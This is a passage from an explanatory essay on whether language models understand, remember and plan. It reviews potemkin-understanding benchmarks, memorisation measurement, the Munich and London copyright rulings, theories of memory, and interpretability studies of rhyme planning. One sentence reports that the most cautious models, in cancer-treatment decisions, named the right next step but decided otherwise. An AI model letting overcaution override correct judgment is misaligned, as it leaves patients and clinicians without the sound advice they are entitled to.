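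The fifth condition is that some process of selection gave the state its function. Toads have visual states that respond to small, dark, moving objects, and evolution preserved these states because they helped toads catch flies. Training selects weights because they reduce prediction errors, which could give a feature a function in a similar way. On this account, a feature with the function of indicating the bridge could misrepresent the topic, which a mere correlate can't do. It would be in error if it were active when the topic was something else, as it was when Claude described its own body.

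Still, training rewarded the bridge feature for helping to predict text, so its function may be to track talk about the bridge rather than the bridge itself. The feature also responds to pictures, which counts against the narrowest version of this objection, that it tracks only certain words. Other sceptics hold that a state can't be about anything without conscious experience, so no intervention on a network will persuade them. Goldstein and Levinstein mostly set such theories aside. They conclude that models have robust internal representations, but leave open whether models are also disposed to act in the stable ways that beliefs and desires require.

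### Models that define a concept and misapply it

In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) give an example in which GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes the first line with the third and the second with the fourth, but then wrote a verse that didn't rhyme. When they asked about the verse, GPT-4o recognised that the words didn't rhyme. They call such failures "potemkins", after the sham villages that Potemkin is said to have built.

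Their argument concerns what exams can show. Let X be all the texts relevant to a concept, such as possible definitions and examples of a haiku. An interpretation f labels each of them valid or invalid, and f* is the correct interpretation. People misunderstand concepts in only a limited number of ways, so an examiner can choose a small set of questions S, a "keystone", that nobody with a human misunderstanding would answer entirely correctly. A model has potemkin understanding if

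f(x) = f*(x) for every x in S, but f ≠ f*.

In other words, it passes the test that would convince us in a person's case and still has the concept wrong.

To measure how often this happens, the researchers asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers tested whether it could classify examples, produce new ones under given constraints, and edit examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept. They doubled the classification error rate so that guessing would score 1, but the table gives the undoubled share of wrong answers.

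| Task | All models | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify | 28% | 24% (DeepSeek-R1) | 33% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Generate | 40% | 23% (Claude 3.5) | 62% (Qwen2-VL) |
| Edit | 40% | 29% (Claude 3.5) | 52% (DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2-VL) |

The researchers also had models produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then judge their own output in a separate query. The models contradicted themselves in about 11% of cases overall, with rates of 32% for GPT-4o and under 2% for o3-mini. A model that contradicts itself is not just applying its own consistent version of the concept.

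A post on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects that students also memorise definitions they can't apply, and that the study has no human comparison group. Mancoridis and colleagues answer a similar worry only with examples of mistakes they think no person who understood the concept would make. The post also argues that doubling inflates the results. It halves the rates for all three tasks, but the researchers had doubled only the classification rate. It still accepts the results as some evidence that models generalise badly, and says people would probably do better.

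Some of the tasks were hard for reasons unrelated to the concept. One asked for a three-by-three table of payoffs in which every number was different and an exact number of outcomes were Pareto optimal, meaning that no player could do better without another doing worse. Someone who understands Pareto optimality could easily make a mistake here. If understanding requires f = f* for every possible case, one careless mistake shows that a person doesn't understand the concept. Each model also produced only one example per concept, so its generation rate has a standard error of about nine percentage points.

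Nobody appears to have published a rerun of this benchmark on the models of late 2026, so its error rates may not apply to them. Related studies still find a gap between stating knowledge and applying it, though its size varies a lot. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) tests whether models can recognise a character's state of mind and then use it to predict or judge behaviour. On one set of stories, a Llama model scored 99.4% on recognition and 27.5% on application. On another set, the gap was below nine percentage points for every model tested. *A collective capability boundary in frontier large language models* (2026) examines decisions about cancer treatment. Models mentioned the right next step but decided otherwise in 3.1% to 9.1% of cases. The most cautious models did this most often, so the cause may be caution more than a failure to understand.

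Van Duijn and colleagues give three possible explanations for such gaps. The model may lack the capacity, have it but not use it unprompted, or have the right representations but not act on them. Models do better at social tasks when a prompt guides them through the reasoning, which supports the second explanation. To decide between the three, van Duijn and colleagues propose editing a model's representations of other players' beliefs while it plays a cooperative card game and checking whether its moves change, much as the Othello experiment did with representations of the board.

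### Research mathematics and ordinary work

By late 2026, models were solving very hard problems. OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest level of a mathematics benchmark run by the research group Epoch AI, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, the latest in a series of tests of whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules for itself. Beckmann and Queloz had used this series to illustrate that models apply principles learned in training more easily than they discover new ones. That limit on models' understanding no longer holds, at least for this kind of test.

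Epoch AI also tested models on its own staff's work. In the October round, six models attempted 11 tasks that ranged from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In November, Hong (2026) reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models in Epoch's own index of benchmark results.

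These results are compatible. A FrontierMath problem states everything a solver needs and has an answer a computer can check. In Epoch's tasks, a model had to gather the context itself and judge what mattered to the reader. A model could understand number theory very well and still have a poor sense of what makes a research article worth reading, as some mathematicians do. The staff standard is also demanding, and a model whose work was not good enough to use may still have understood most of the task.

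### What errors show

Cappelen and Dever, whose "Whole Hog Thesis" credits ChatGPT with a full set of mental capacities, argue that it is a fallacy to infer from a model's poor performance that it has no mind, since reasoning badly is still reasoning, just as playing chess badly is still playing chess.

As a point about logic, this is correct. "It made a mistake, so it doesn't understand" is not a valid argument for people or machines. But errors can still be evidence. If U means that a system understands rhyme schemes and F that it fails to produce one, then by Bayes' theorem

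P(U | F) / P(not-U | F) = [P(U) / P(not-U)] × [P(F | U) / P(F | not-U)].

Suppose students who understand rhyme schemes fail 5% of the time, and students who have only memorised the definition fail 50% of the time. If a student is equally likely to be in either group, one failure changes the odds that the student understands from 1:1 to 1:10, and the probability falls from 50% to about 9%.

We don't know either failure rate for a model. A system that has never heard speech might misjudge rhymes even if it understands the rhyme scheme. Mancoridis and colleagues warn that a model's success on an exam designed for people may not mean what a person's success means, and the same caution applies to its failures. The pattern of errors is more informative than their number. BERT made errors where counting shared words gives the wrong answer, which is good evidence that it was using that shortcut.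 Scattered errors on long or fiddly tasks are weaker evidence against understanding, because a system that understood the concept would make them too.

How much an error counts also depends on the conclusion drawn from it. A failed rhyme is evidence about whether a model understands rhyme, but it is little evidence about whether the model understands contract law or has a mind at all. Cappelen and Dever's charge is therefore sound against sweeping denials based on a few embarrassing answers, but not against someone who uses a systematic pattern of failure to deny a particular kind of understanding. Goldstein and Levinstein describe Cappelen and Dever as arguing directly from the fact that models answer questions and make suggestions to the conclusion that models have beliefs and desires. If that is right, Cappelen and Dever must also accept that bad answers can count against that conclusion.

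### Sound mechanisms and shortcuts in one model

The experiments on features and the studies of failure can both be right, because a single model contains mechanisms of very different quality, which Beckmann and Queloz call a "motley mix". A model can hold a vast number of mechanisms, and training does little to remove a crude one if it helps with some predictions. Several mechanisms often work on the same problem at once, and the answer depends on their combined effect.

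When Claude 3.5 adds 36 and 59, one mechanism estimates the total at roughly 92, another works out that it ends in 5, and a third works out that it ends in 95. Combining these gives 95. When it completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", one pathway responds to words like "plays" and "sport" by making every sport more likely, while another goes from Jordan to basketball. Even the Othello model has a large set of narrow rules alongside its record of the board. One rule updates certain squares only after a move to A4, and only if particular neighbouring squares are occupied.

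Merullo and colleagues separated the mechanisms by how widely a model uses them. They measured whether small changes to a weight harm predictions across many kinds of input or only in a few cases. When they removed the narrowly used parts, the model largely lost its ability to recite memorised text and to answer factual questions without a source, but it mostly kept its logical reasoning.

People rely on shortcuts too. Someone who knows how to check an argument may still accept a bad one because its conclusion sounds true. But Beckmann and Queloz think people can notice this and override the shortcut, whereas models seem to lack central control over their mechanisms. They cite studies in which researchers found a circuit (a group of components that work together) that correctly processes an argument's logical form. Other mechanisms, which respond to whether the statements are plausible, can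 overpower it, so the model can still answer like someone who doesn't understand what makes an argument valid. For example, it readily accepts a valid argument about apples and fruit, but is less likely to accept an equally valid one with the premise that all vegetation is an institution.

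## Remembering: stored text, context and recollection

### Storing, retrieving, knowing and recollecting

Reciting memorised text, the ability that Merullo and colleagues largely removed, is only one of the things people call remembering. A diary in a locked drawer stores what happened on 4 June whether or not anyone opens it. Retrieving the entry is a further step, which can fail while the entry is still there, for instance because the key is missing.

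Knowing a fact is different from recollecting an event. Most people who know that Paris is the capital of France can't recall learning it. The psychologist Endel Tulving called such knowledge semantic memory and contrasted it with episodic memory, the memory of having gone through a particular event. Someone who knows about their third birthday only from the family album has a semantic memory of it. Knowing a poem by heart differs from both. The philosopher Henri Bergson observed that a person can recite a lesson without recalling any of the times they studied it.

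"It remembers my allergy" usually means only that the model has kept a fact. "It remembers our conversation on Monday" may mean that the model has kept some facts from the conversation, or that it recollects having the conversation, which is a much stronger claim.

### What lasts when a conversation ends

Van Duijn and colleagues describe language models as "memory-less functions" because their output depends only on the weights and the current input. They discuss three ways to give an agent memory: training the model further, using long context windows and compressing what goes into them, and managing a separate store of notes. These match the three places where Lin locates a system's information.

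| Where | What persists | What can change it | When the conversation ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Facts, skills and some passages word for word | Further training | They stay exactly as they were |
| Context window | The conversation so far, if it fits | Each new message; software may also cut or summarise old ones | A new conversation starts without it |
| Saved notes | Statements about the user, or records of earlier chats | The user, the model or the product can add, edit or delete them | They remain, and the product can insert them later |

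After a conversation ends, the company may keep the transcript. If the user reopens the conversation a week later, the software can feed the whole transcript back to the model. The company may also train a later model on the transcript, and some of it could then enter that model's weights.

Notes usually preserve less. A product that saves "allergic to nuts" may drop the rest of Monday's conversation, such as the user's remark that the reaction was mild and happened twenty years ago. If the note is wrong, the model generally has nothing to check it against.

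### How researchers measure memorisation

To find out whether the weights contain a particular text, researchers usually take a passage from the training data, give the model the opening and check whether it continues word for word. If the model always picks the likeliest token, the result is a plain yes or no. But chatbots usually pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, and users can try more than once. Hayes and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore propose measuring how likely the passage is to come out. For an opening of a tokens and a continuation of j tokens, the probability of an exact continuation is

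p_z = P(token_(a+1) | token_1, …, token_a) × … × P(token_(a+j) | token_1, …, token_(a+j−1)).

Researchers calculate this number by running the model once on the whole passage and multiplying the probabilities it gives to the actual tokens, so they don't have to generate any text.

Small differences per token have a large effect. If a model gives each of 50 tokens a probability of 0.99, the whole passage comes out with probability 0.99^50 ≈ 0.61. At 0.9 per token, the probability is 0.9^50 ≈ 0.005. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the number of attempts n needed to obtain the passage at least once with probability p:

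n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − p_z).

For a 95% chance of success, a user would need 4 attempts in the first case and 580 in the second.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, applied this measure to 200 books and 14 models. About every ten characters through each book, they took 100 tokens, used the first 50 as the prompt and computed the probability of the other 50. They counted a passage as extracted if that probability was at least 0.1%, an average of about 87% per token. Most models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel almost entirely. Given only the first few words of the Harry Potter novel, it produced a nearly perfect copy of the whole book.

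Producing a text doesn't always show that a model has stored it. A model can write "cat" a thousand times on request, or work out a sum it has never seen. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, therefore count only the information that a trained model has about a passage beyond what a reference model could supply from general patterns in the data. They measure information by how far one can compress the passage with a model's help. A passage to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits to encode, so

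memorised bits = (bits needed with the reference model) − (bits needed with both models).

Suppose the reference model gives each token of the 50-token passage a probability of 0.1. Encoding the passage with that model takes 166 bits. With a model that gives each token 0.99, it takes only 0.7 bits, so that model has memorised about 165 bits. With a model that gives each token 0.9, it takes 7.6 bits, so that model has memorised about 158. The 0.99 model is over a hundred times more likely than the 0.9 model to reproduce the passage exactly, yet the two hold almost the same amount of information about it. A low extraction probability is therefore poor evidence that a model has retained little.

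Morris and colleagues also estimated how much a model can memorise in total. They trained small models on random sequences, which contain no general patterns to learn. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so it contained 64 × log₂ 2,048 = 704 bits. As they added sequences, the amount memorised rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. Doubling the number of bits used to store each weight raised the average amount memorised only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight. On ordinary text, the models memorised individual passages until they reached capacity, then began to learn patterns that hold across passages.

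Other experiments give different figures. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, estimated that models store about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines this estimate with that of Morris and colleagues to give a range of 2 to 4 bits. However, *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found only 0.78 bits in an experiment that followed Morris and colleagues but used random labels.

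At 3.6 bits each, the 70 billion weights of Llama 3.1 70B would hold 252 billion bits. Meta trained the model on about 15 trillion tokens, or about 60 for every bit of capacity, so it can't have stored more than a small part of them word for word. But if English prose compresses to about one bit per character, the same capacity could hold more than 900,000 novels the length of *The Great Gatsby*, which has 270,870 characters. Both calculations are extrapolations, because the 3.6-bit estimate comes from models with at most 20 million weights.

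Morris and colleagues also found that when the training set was large enough, their models reproduced passages from it no more often than passages that weren't in it. Repetition probably explains much of the difference between this finding and the Harry Potter result. Morris and colleagues had carefully removed duplicates from their training text, whereas the web has many copies of Harry Potter and quotations from it.

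### Two courts on whether a model contains a work

Cooper and colleagues found that the same model can contain one book and hardly anything of another. Their results fit neither side's description in copyright lawsuits, where authors tend to describe language models as giant copying machines and AI companies say the weights hold only statistical correlations. In November 2025, courts in London and Munich ruled a week apart on whether a model contained particular works and reached opposite conclusions.

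In the Munich case, GEMA, a society that manages the rights of composers and lyricists, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine German songs, including Reinhard Mey's "Über den Wolken". According to Mondaq's *The Historic Ruling Of The Regional Court In Munich*, both sides agreed that OpenAI had used the lyrics to train its models. OpenAI argued that the models reflect patterns in the training data as a whole and don't store specific texts. But ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of the lyrics almost word for word in response to requests as simple as "What are the lyrics to the song [title]?", and the court considered the texts too long and complex for this to be a coincidence. It found that the models' parameters contained the lyrics in reproducible form. PwC's *LG München* reports that the court thought it irrelevant that the parameters express only probabilities. GEMA didn't have to show where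 in the model the lyrics were.

In London, the photo agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI, arguing among other things that its image generator, Stable Diffusion, was itself an infringing copy of Getty's photographs. The High Court held that an infringing copy must at some time have consisted of, contained or stored a copy of the work, according to Mondaq's *U.K. High Court Issues First Major Ruling On Generative AI And IP*. Adde (2026) reports in *Getty Images v Stability AI* that, on the evidence, the model's weights had never done so. Getty had also complained about copying during training and about generated pictures that resembled its own, but it dropped both complaints at the end of the trial, so the court didn't decide them. Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains that Getty couldn't show that any of the training took place in Britain.

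The outcomes differ partly because the evidence differed. The Munich court had nearly exact copies of nine particular texts. Popular lyrics appear on many websites, so a model may well store them without storing any one photograph among millions. A court could therefore accept both findings of fact.

The courts also seem to disagree about what it means for a model to contain a work. In 2026 the Munich court ruled against Suno, whose model generates music, and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which discards some of the original data but still yields a recognisable picture or song. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) describes this ruling as directly contradicting the Getty ruling. The comparison is convincing when a short request reliably brings out a long text, but weaker when a user must supply half the text or try thousands of times, because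 the user then supplies much of the information or does much of the selecting. Cooper and colleagues suggest that the law may need a stricter threshold than the 0.1% they chose for scientific purposes.

Neither ruling is final. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court. In April 2026 the company repeated that its models store no copies that anyone could simply call up, according to Deutschlandfunk's *ChatGPT-Firma geht gegen Urteil zu Nutzung von Liedtexten* (2026). According to Popple and Acton (2026), the London judge allowed Getty to appeal on the infringing-copy claim. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, and Legal 500's *The Gruffalo Goes To Court* (2026) still described the appeal as ongoing on 23 November.

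The higher courts' decisions will be about storage, and storing something doesn't seem to be enough for remembering it. It would be odd to say, for example, that an MP3 file remembers the song it stores.

### Traces and imagination

C. B. Martin and Max Deutscher gave the classic account of what remembering requires beyond storage in their 1966 article *Remembering*. According to their causal theory, a person remembers an event only if

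1. the person now represents it with reasonable accuracy,
2. the person experienced it at the time, and
3. that experience left a trace in the person, and the trace helps to produce the present representation.

One of their examples shows why the third condition mentions a trace. A man sees a car accident and describes it to a friend. A blow to the head later erases his memory of the accident, and the friend repeats the description to him. The man can now describe the accident correctly, and his original experience is one of the causes of his description. But he has relearned what happened, because the information survived only in his friend.

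In another example, a painter paints what he takes to be an imaginary farmyard, but his parents recognise it as a place he saw as a child. Martin and Deutscher say that he is remembering the farmyard without realising it. On their view, a person can remember something without any feeling of remembering.

Kourken Michaelian denies that remembering requires a trace. In *Mental Time Travel* (2016), he argues that to remember is to imagine an event from one's own past. People reconstruct an event each time they remember it, and they often add details they learned later. Brain scans also show a large overlap between remembering the past and imagining the future. According to Michaelian, people remember when a reliable, properly working system for constructing such episodes represents an event from their personal past. Information from the original experience normally contributes, but it doesn't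 have to.

Suppose a model recites William Blake's "The Tyger". Training on copies of the poem changed the weights, and those changes now help produce the recitation, much as the causal theory requires. Morris and colleagues' comparison with a reference model can test this, because it distinguishes between what a model retained from a text and what it could have worked out anyway. The same weights also serve many other purposes, so the poem has no separate trace, but this is probably true of brains as well. A more serious doubt is whether processing text during training counts as experiencing it. If a weaker kind of contact is enough, the model remembers the poem in roughly the way a person knows one by heart, without recollecting any occasion of reading it. Michaelian's theory doesn't apply here, since it is about remembering events.

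The nut allergy that a user mentioned ten minutes ago is a harder case. The message is still part of the input, so the model may seem to be reading rather than remembering, like someone who answers a letter with the letter open on the desk. But the software usually keeps the keys and values that the network computed when the message arrived. These look like a trace, since they are a lasting state that the message produced and that helps to produce the recipe. If the software instead discards them and recomputes them from the transcript, the network has in effect reread the message. The answer will normally be the same either way. A strict causal theorist would have to say that the model remembers in the first case and rereads in the second, although the user could never tell. That position is defensible because the theory is about causes, but it suggests that the distinction matters less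 for a system that can reread its entire past in a moment than it does for people.

On Michaelian's view, a model's statement "You told me at the start of our chat" could express a memory, since it represents an event in the conversation and models are often right about such events while the text is in the context window. It is less clear that a model has a system whose function is to reconstruct its own past, because it produces this statement in the same way as it produces sentences about Napoleon.

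On Thursday, in a new conversation, the product inserts the saved note about the allergy. For the language model alone, this resembles the friend's story about the accident, because the information came back from outside. In *The Extended Mind* (1998), Andy Clark and David Chalmers give a reason to count such notes as part of the mind that uses them. They describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps the information he needs in a notebook, including the address of a museum. They argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so he believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked it up. If an agent's files are likewise part of the agent, it knew about the allergy all week. But it may know nothing about Monday's conversation. Even a note that read "On Monday the user mentioned an allergy" would only give it a fact about the conversation, just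 as a person can learn from an old diary that they once visited Rome.

Suppose a user with no saved notes asks about "our talk about Lisbon last week", and the model describes a talk that never happened. Neither theory counts this as remembering, because there was no event to leave a trace, and a process that supplies details for whatever the user suggests isn't reliable.

The theories disagree about some true reports. Suppose the talk did take place and the model, which has no record of it, correctly guesses that it was about trams and custard tarts. According to the causal theory, the model can't be remembering, because nothing from the talk reached it. Michaelian can also deny that a lucky guess is a memory. But if a system had the function of reconstructing its own past, and was nearly always right using only general knowledge, his theory would have to count its reports as memories. For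 people this is mostly a theoretical worry, because hardly anyone could reliably describe their own past without having retained something from it. Chatbot conversations are much more alike than people's pasts, so a system could guess more about them correctly. Users who ask whether a chatbot remembers something usually want to know whether the information was kept, and the causal theory is the better guide to that.

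### What scrub jays remember

Psychologists can't ask animals whether they recall an event. In 1998, Nicola Clayton and Anthony Dickinson found a way to test part of this ability in scrub jays, which hide food and come back for it. They let the jays hide peanuts and wax worms, which the birds prefer. Some of the jays had learned that worms rot after a few days. These jays searched mainly where they had hidden worms after 4 hours, but mainly where they had hidden peanuts after 124 hours. Jays that had never found rotten worms still looked for worms after 124 hours. The experimenters had removed the food before the search, so the birds couldn't have followed its smell.

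The jays had apparently retained what they hid, where they hid it and how long ago. Clayton and Dickinson called this "episodic-like" memory, because the behaviour doesn't show whether a jay relives the hiding. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, says that many people treat subjective experience as part of the definition of episodic memory. He cites the jays' memory as an unconscious counterpart, which researchers can study without settling whether the jays have such experience.

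An agent with a dated log could easily pass a written version of the test. If the log contains the entry "Monday, 9:00: hid worms in tray A", the agent only has to combine this with the general knowledge that worms rot. Without a log or a transcript it would fail, because using a model leaves no record in its weights. But the agent's success would be less surprising than the jays', since the log records in words what researchers had to infer from the birds' choices. Sceptics have suggested that the jays might respond to how faint a memory has become, without representing when they hid the food. A similar suspicion about the agent would be easy to test by changing the date in the log and checking whether the agent searches somewhere else.

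### Chalmers's threads

Whether a saved note counts as memory depends on whether it belongs to the system that remembers. Chalmers instead uses a kind of memory to decide what the system is. Congdon, reviewing Chalmers's paper on a personal website, quotes its definition of a thread. In that definition, Chalmers calls succession, the handover of the conversational history from one running instance to the next, "roughly a 'memory' relation". *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* recounts his comparison with an Amazon shopping cart, a virtual object that machines in many places implement.

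Chalmers also draws a parallel with the television series *Severance*, in which office workers have two sets of memories, one for work and one for home. If a person goes where the memories go, two people share each worker's body. Similarly, two conversations on the same chip would belong to two different interlocutors, while a conversation that moves from Texas to New York would still belong to one. Chalmers says he leans towards the view that personal identity depends on psychology rather than the body, but he doesn't try to settle the question.

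John Locke tied personal identity to memory in the seventeenth century. Joseph Butler objected that this was circular, because someone can only really remember doing something if they are the person who did it. Chalmers avoids the circularity because he defines succession by where the software sends the transcript, which doesn't require knowing first whether two instances are the same subject. But the "memory" involved may then be only access to a record.

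Congdon objects that a product may send one message to a fast model and the next to a slower one, and treats these as two threads within one conversation. But by the definition Congdon quotes, the second model continues the same thread if it receives the history. In a more troubling example from Congdon, a user tells a chatty assistant to act as a Python interpreter and output only code. The thread continues, but hardly anything remains of the character the user was talking to, so a shared record may be enough for the same thread but not for the same interlocutor.

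Threads can also branch, as happens every day with chatbots. If a user edits the fifth message and continues from there, while the original conversation also goes on, two series of instances share the same first four messages. Chalmers could say that there were two overlapping threads from the start, or that one thread became two. Philosophers who base personal identity on psychology face the same choice in imaginary cases where one person splits into two.

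Chalmers's definition of a thread requires the conversational history itself, so saved notes are not enough to continue one. The assistant that avoids nuts on Thursday has only received a message about the allergy, so it is a different interlocutor from the one the user told on Monday. If the product loaded Monday's entire transcript instead, the thread would continue. Many products do something in between, such as inserting a summary or a few relevant excerpts, and Chalmers's definition doesn't specify how much of the history must be included.

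## Planning: looking ahead, forming plans and keeping to them

In Smallville, the agent that gave a Valentine's Day party wrote a plan for each day and kept it in its file. People also say that a model plans when it chooses a rhyme before writing the line that ends with it, or when it works out how to solve a puzzle. These are different achievements, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

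### Four things called planning

Planning can mean look-ahead, a written plan, search or intention. A speaker who says "an" is usually looking ahead to a word that begins with a vowel sound. A student who outlines an essay before writing it has a written plan. A removal firm searches when it works out how to load a van so that nothing heavy ends up on the china. Someone who decides in March to move house in June has an intention when they treat the matter as settled and start clearing the attic. A system can have any of these without the others, and each can fail in its own way.

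| | What the system does | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| **Look-ahead** | Represents a later word and chooses earlier words to suit it | Changing the representation leaves the earlier words as they were |
| **Written plan** | Writes down steps and relies on them | Someone alters the steps and the system does the same as before |
| **Search** | Finds permitted actions that lead from a starting point to a goal | The actions break a rule or miss the goal, or the system offers a plan for an impossible goal |
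| **Intention** | Settles what to do later and acts accordingly | The system drops the decision for no reason, or ignores it when choosing what to do next |

The philosopher Michael Bratman gave an influential account of intention in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). He argued that intentions have their own function and can't be explained as combinations of beliefs and desires, as some philosophers had proposed. A person can want to spend Friday evening in Oslo and also want to spend it at home, but can't sensibly intend both. Once she intends to go to Oslo, she has to work out how to get there, and she stops considering options that don't fit, such as having friends to dinner at home. She doesn't keep reconsidering the trip, although she would if she heard that the airport had closed. Her plan can be partial, leaving the choice of hotel for later. Bratman thought that people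 need such plans because they often have little time to think when they have to act, and because others have to be able to rely on what they will do.

### A rhyme chosen before the line

The best-known evidence of look-ahead in a language model comes from poetry. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and had it complete the couplet. It wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". A model could do this by writing a sensible line and looking for a rhyme only at the last word. Anthropic, where the researchers work, had guessed that Claude wrote without much forethought.

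To find out, the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network, built from 30 million features, and traced which features had contributed to "rabbit". They traced the word back to the line break, where features for the sound of "grab it" had activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit", before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features also contributed, through features for comparisons, to the word "like" earlier in the line, so the word planned for the end of the line influenced the wording before it.

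The substitute copies the network imperfectly, so this was only a hypothesis about Claude. The researchers then tested it by intervening on the real model. When they suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, Claude tended to end the line with "habit", as in "His hunger was a powerful habit", which has no comparison in it. When they suppressed both candidates and injected a feature for "green", taken from another poem, "green" became the likely last word. The same intervention at other positions had no effect.

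They also injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it had written "Illuminating the peaceful night". With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme with "light" but makes sense.

The injections show that Claude can write towards a word once that word is in place, and the carrot poem is good evidence that look-ahead occurs. It is less clear how often Claude looks ahead without an injection. The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined, and they don't know whether the model improvised the others or their tool missed the plan. They also report that their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the published cases are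 successes, so the carrot poem is poor evidence of how common look-ahead is.

### Preparing for a word or happening to help

In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) set two conditions for saying that a model plans. Its representation of a later word must cause it to write that word, which they call forward planning, and must also cause it to write words that lead up to that word, which they call backward planning. They point out that a model needs no plan to write 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, although anyone could predict its future outputs. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a representation of Austin may be active as early as "Texas" and cause the model to write "Austin" later. But the model would probably have written "is" anyway, so the second condition isn't met. Claude's representation of "rabbit" meets both conditions, because it also helped to produce the earlier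 word "like".

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, compare two explanations for why a network that predicts one token at a time might hold information useful for later ones. The first, pre-caching, is that training has taught the network to compute things that don't help with the next token because they will help with later ones. The second, breadcrumbs, is that what the network computes for the next token also happens to help with later ones. To separate the two, they trained "myopic" models, in which an error at one position never adjusts what the network computes at earlier positions. Such a model can leave breadcrumbs but can't learn to pre-cache. On an artificial task designed to reward preparation, an ordinary model had an error of 0.016 and a myopic one 0.97, compared with 1.26 for always answering zero. On ordinary text, small models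 such as GPT-2 mostly left breadcrumbs, while pre-caching mattered more in a model with 2.8 billion weights.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, describe another source of early features. A network applies the same weights at every position, so if it learns to compute something where that is useful, it may compute it elsewhere too. A feature that appears early may therefore be a by-product. A by-product that went on to shape the words before a rhyme would still be look-ahead, because Hanna and Ameisen's conditions concern what a feature does, not how it arose.

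### How far ahead models look

Hanna and Ameisen tested Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights on sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which should continue with "an" because the word after it is "accountant". Only the 14-billion model reliably chose "an", and the smallest ones always wrote "a". The middle-sized models could often work out a later word but did not prepare for it, and produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". Switching off the "accountant" features where a model had succeeded made "an" less likely, and amplifying such features fivefold where it had failed made "an" much more likely.

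Looking only one word ahead is a limited form of planning. When writing couplets, the Qwen models kept track of the rhyme sound they needed. By changing the features for that sound, Hanna and Ameisen could switch the larger models to a new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the models didn't adjust the rest of the line to prepare for the new rhyme. They were about as likely to reach it from the original wording as from the wording they had produced under the intervention.

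In *What's the Plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion weights and found planning in all of them. They altered a model's internal activity at the end of the first line of a couplet to push the model from one family of rhymes to another. For instance, after a first line ending in "wing", one model's second line changed from "Soaring above where true joy will sing" to "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The new rhyme alone is weak evidence of planning, because the intervention may change how the model represents "wing", the word it has to rhyme with. In that case, a model that chose its rhyme only when it reached the last word would change its rhyme too.

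A second test is more convincing. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model to complete what remained, such as "And stood for years, enduring every". Each model supplied a word that rhymed with the missing line more often than chance, so the earlier words in the second line must already have been suited to that rhyme. Larger models and models trained to follow instructions generally did better.

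The two studies' findings are closer than their conclusions. Hanna and Ameisen found that, in some couplets, features prepared a short phrase such as "in the night". Maar and colleagues closely examined the mechanism in one model, where the rhyme influenced the wording mainly towards the end of the line. Both results fit a plan that covers the last few words, whereas the interventions on Claude changed whole lines.

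Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found that models often don't use information that researchers can read from their activity. In the largest Qwen, Gemma and Llama models they tested, they could read the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break. When they replaced that activity with activity from a poem with a different rhyme, Gemma-3-27B switched to the other rhyme in up to 63% of cases, but the other models almost never did, including a Llama model with 70 billion parameters. Those models used the last word of the first line when producing the rhyme. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) also finds that the small model Gemma-2-2B completes a rhyme by improvising, so a good rhyme alone is not evidence of a plan.

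How far a model plans ahead also depends on the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that models trained on strings from an artificial grammar prepared mainly for the next few tokens, while models trained to find paths held information about much later steps. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which a model must write sentences of a set length that end in a set word, such as ten words ending in "telescope". The length is almost always right for targets of up to ten words, and the median error is still under four words when the target is 24.

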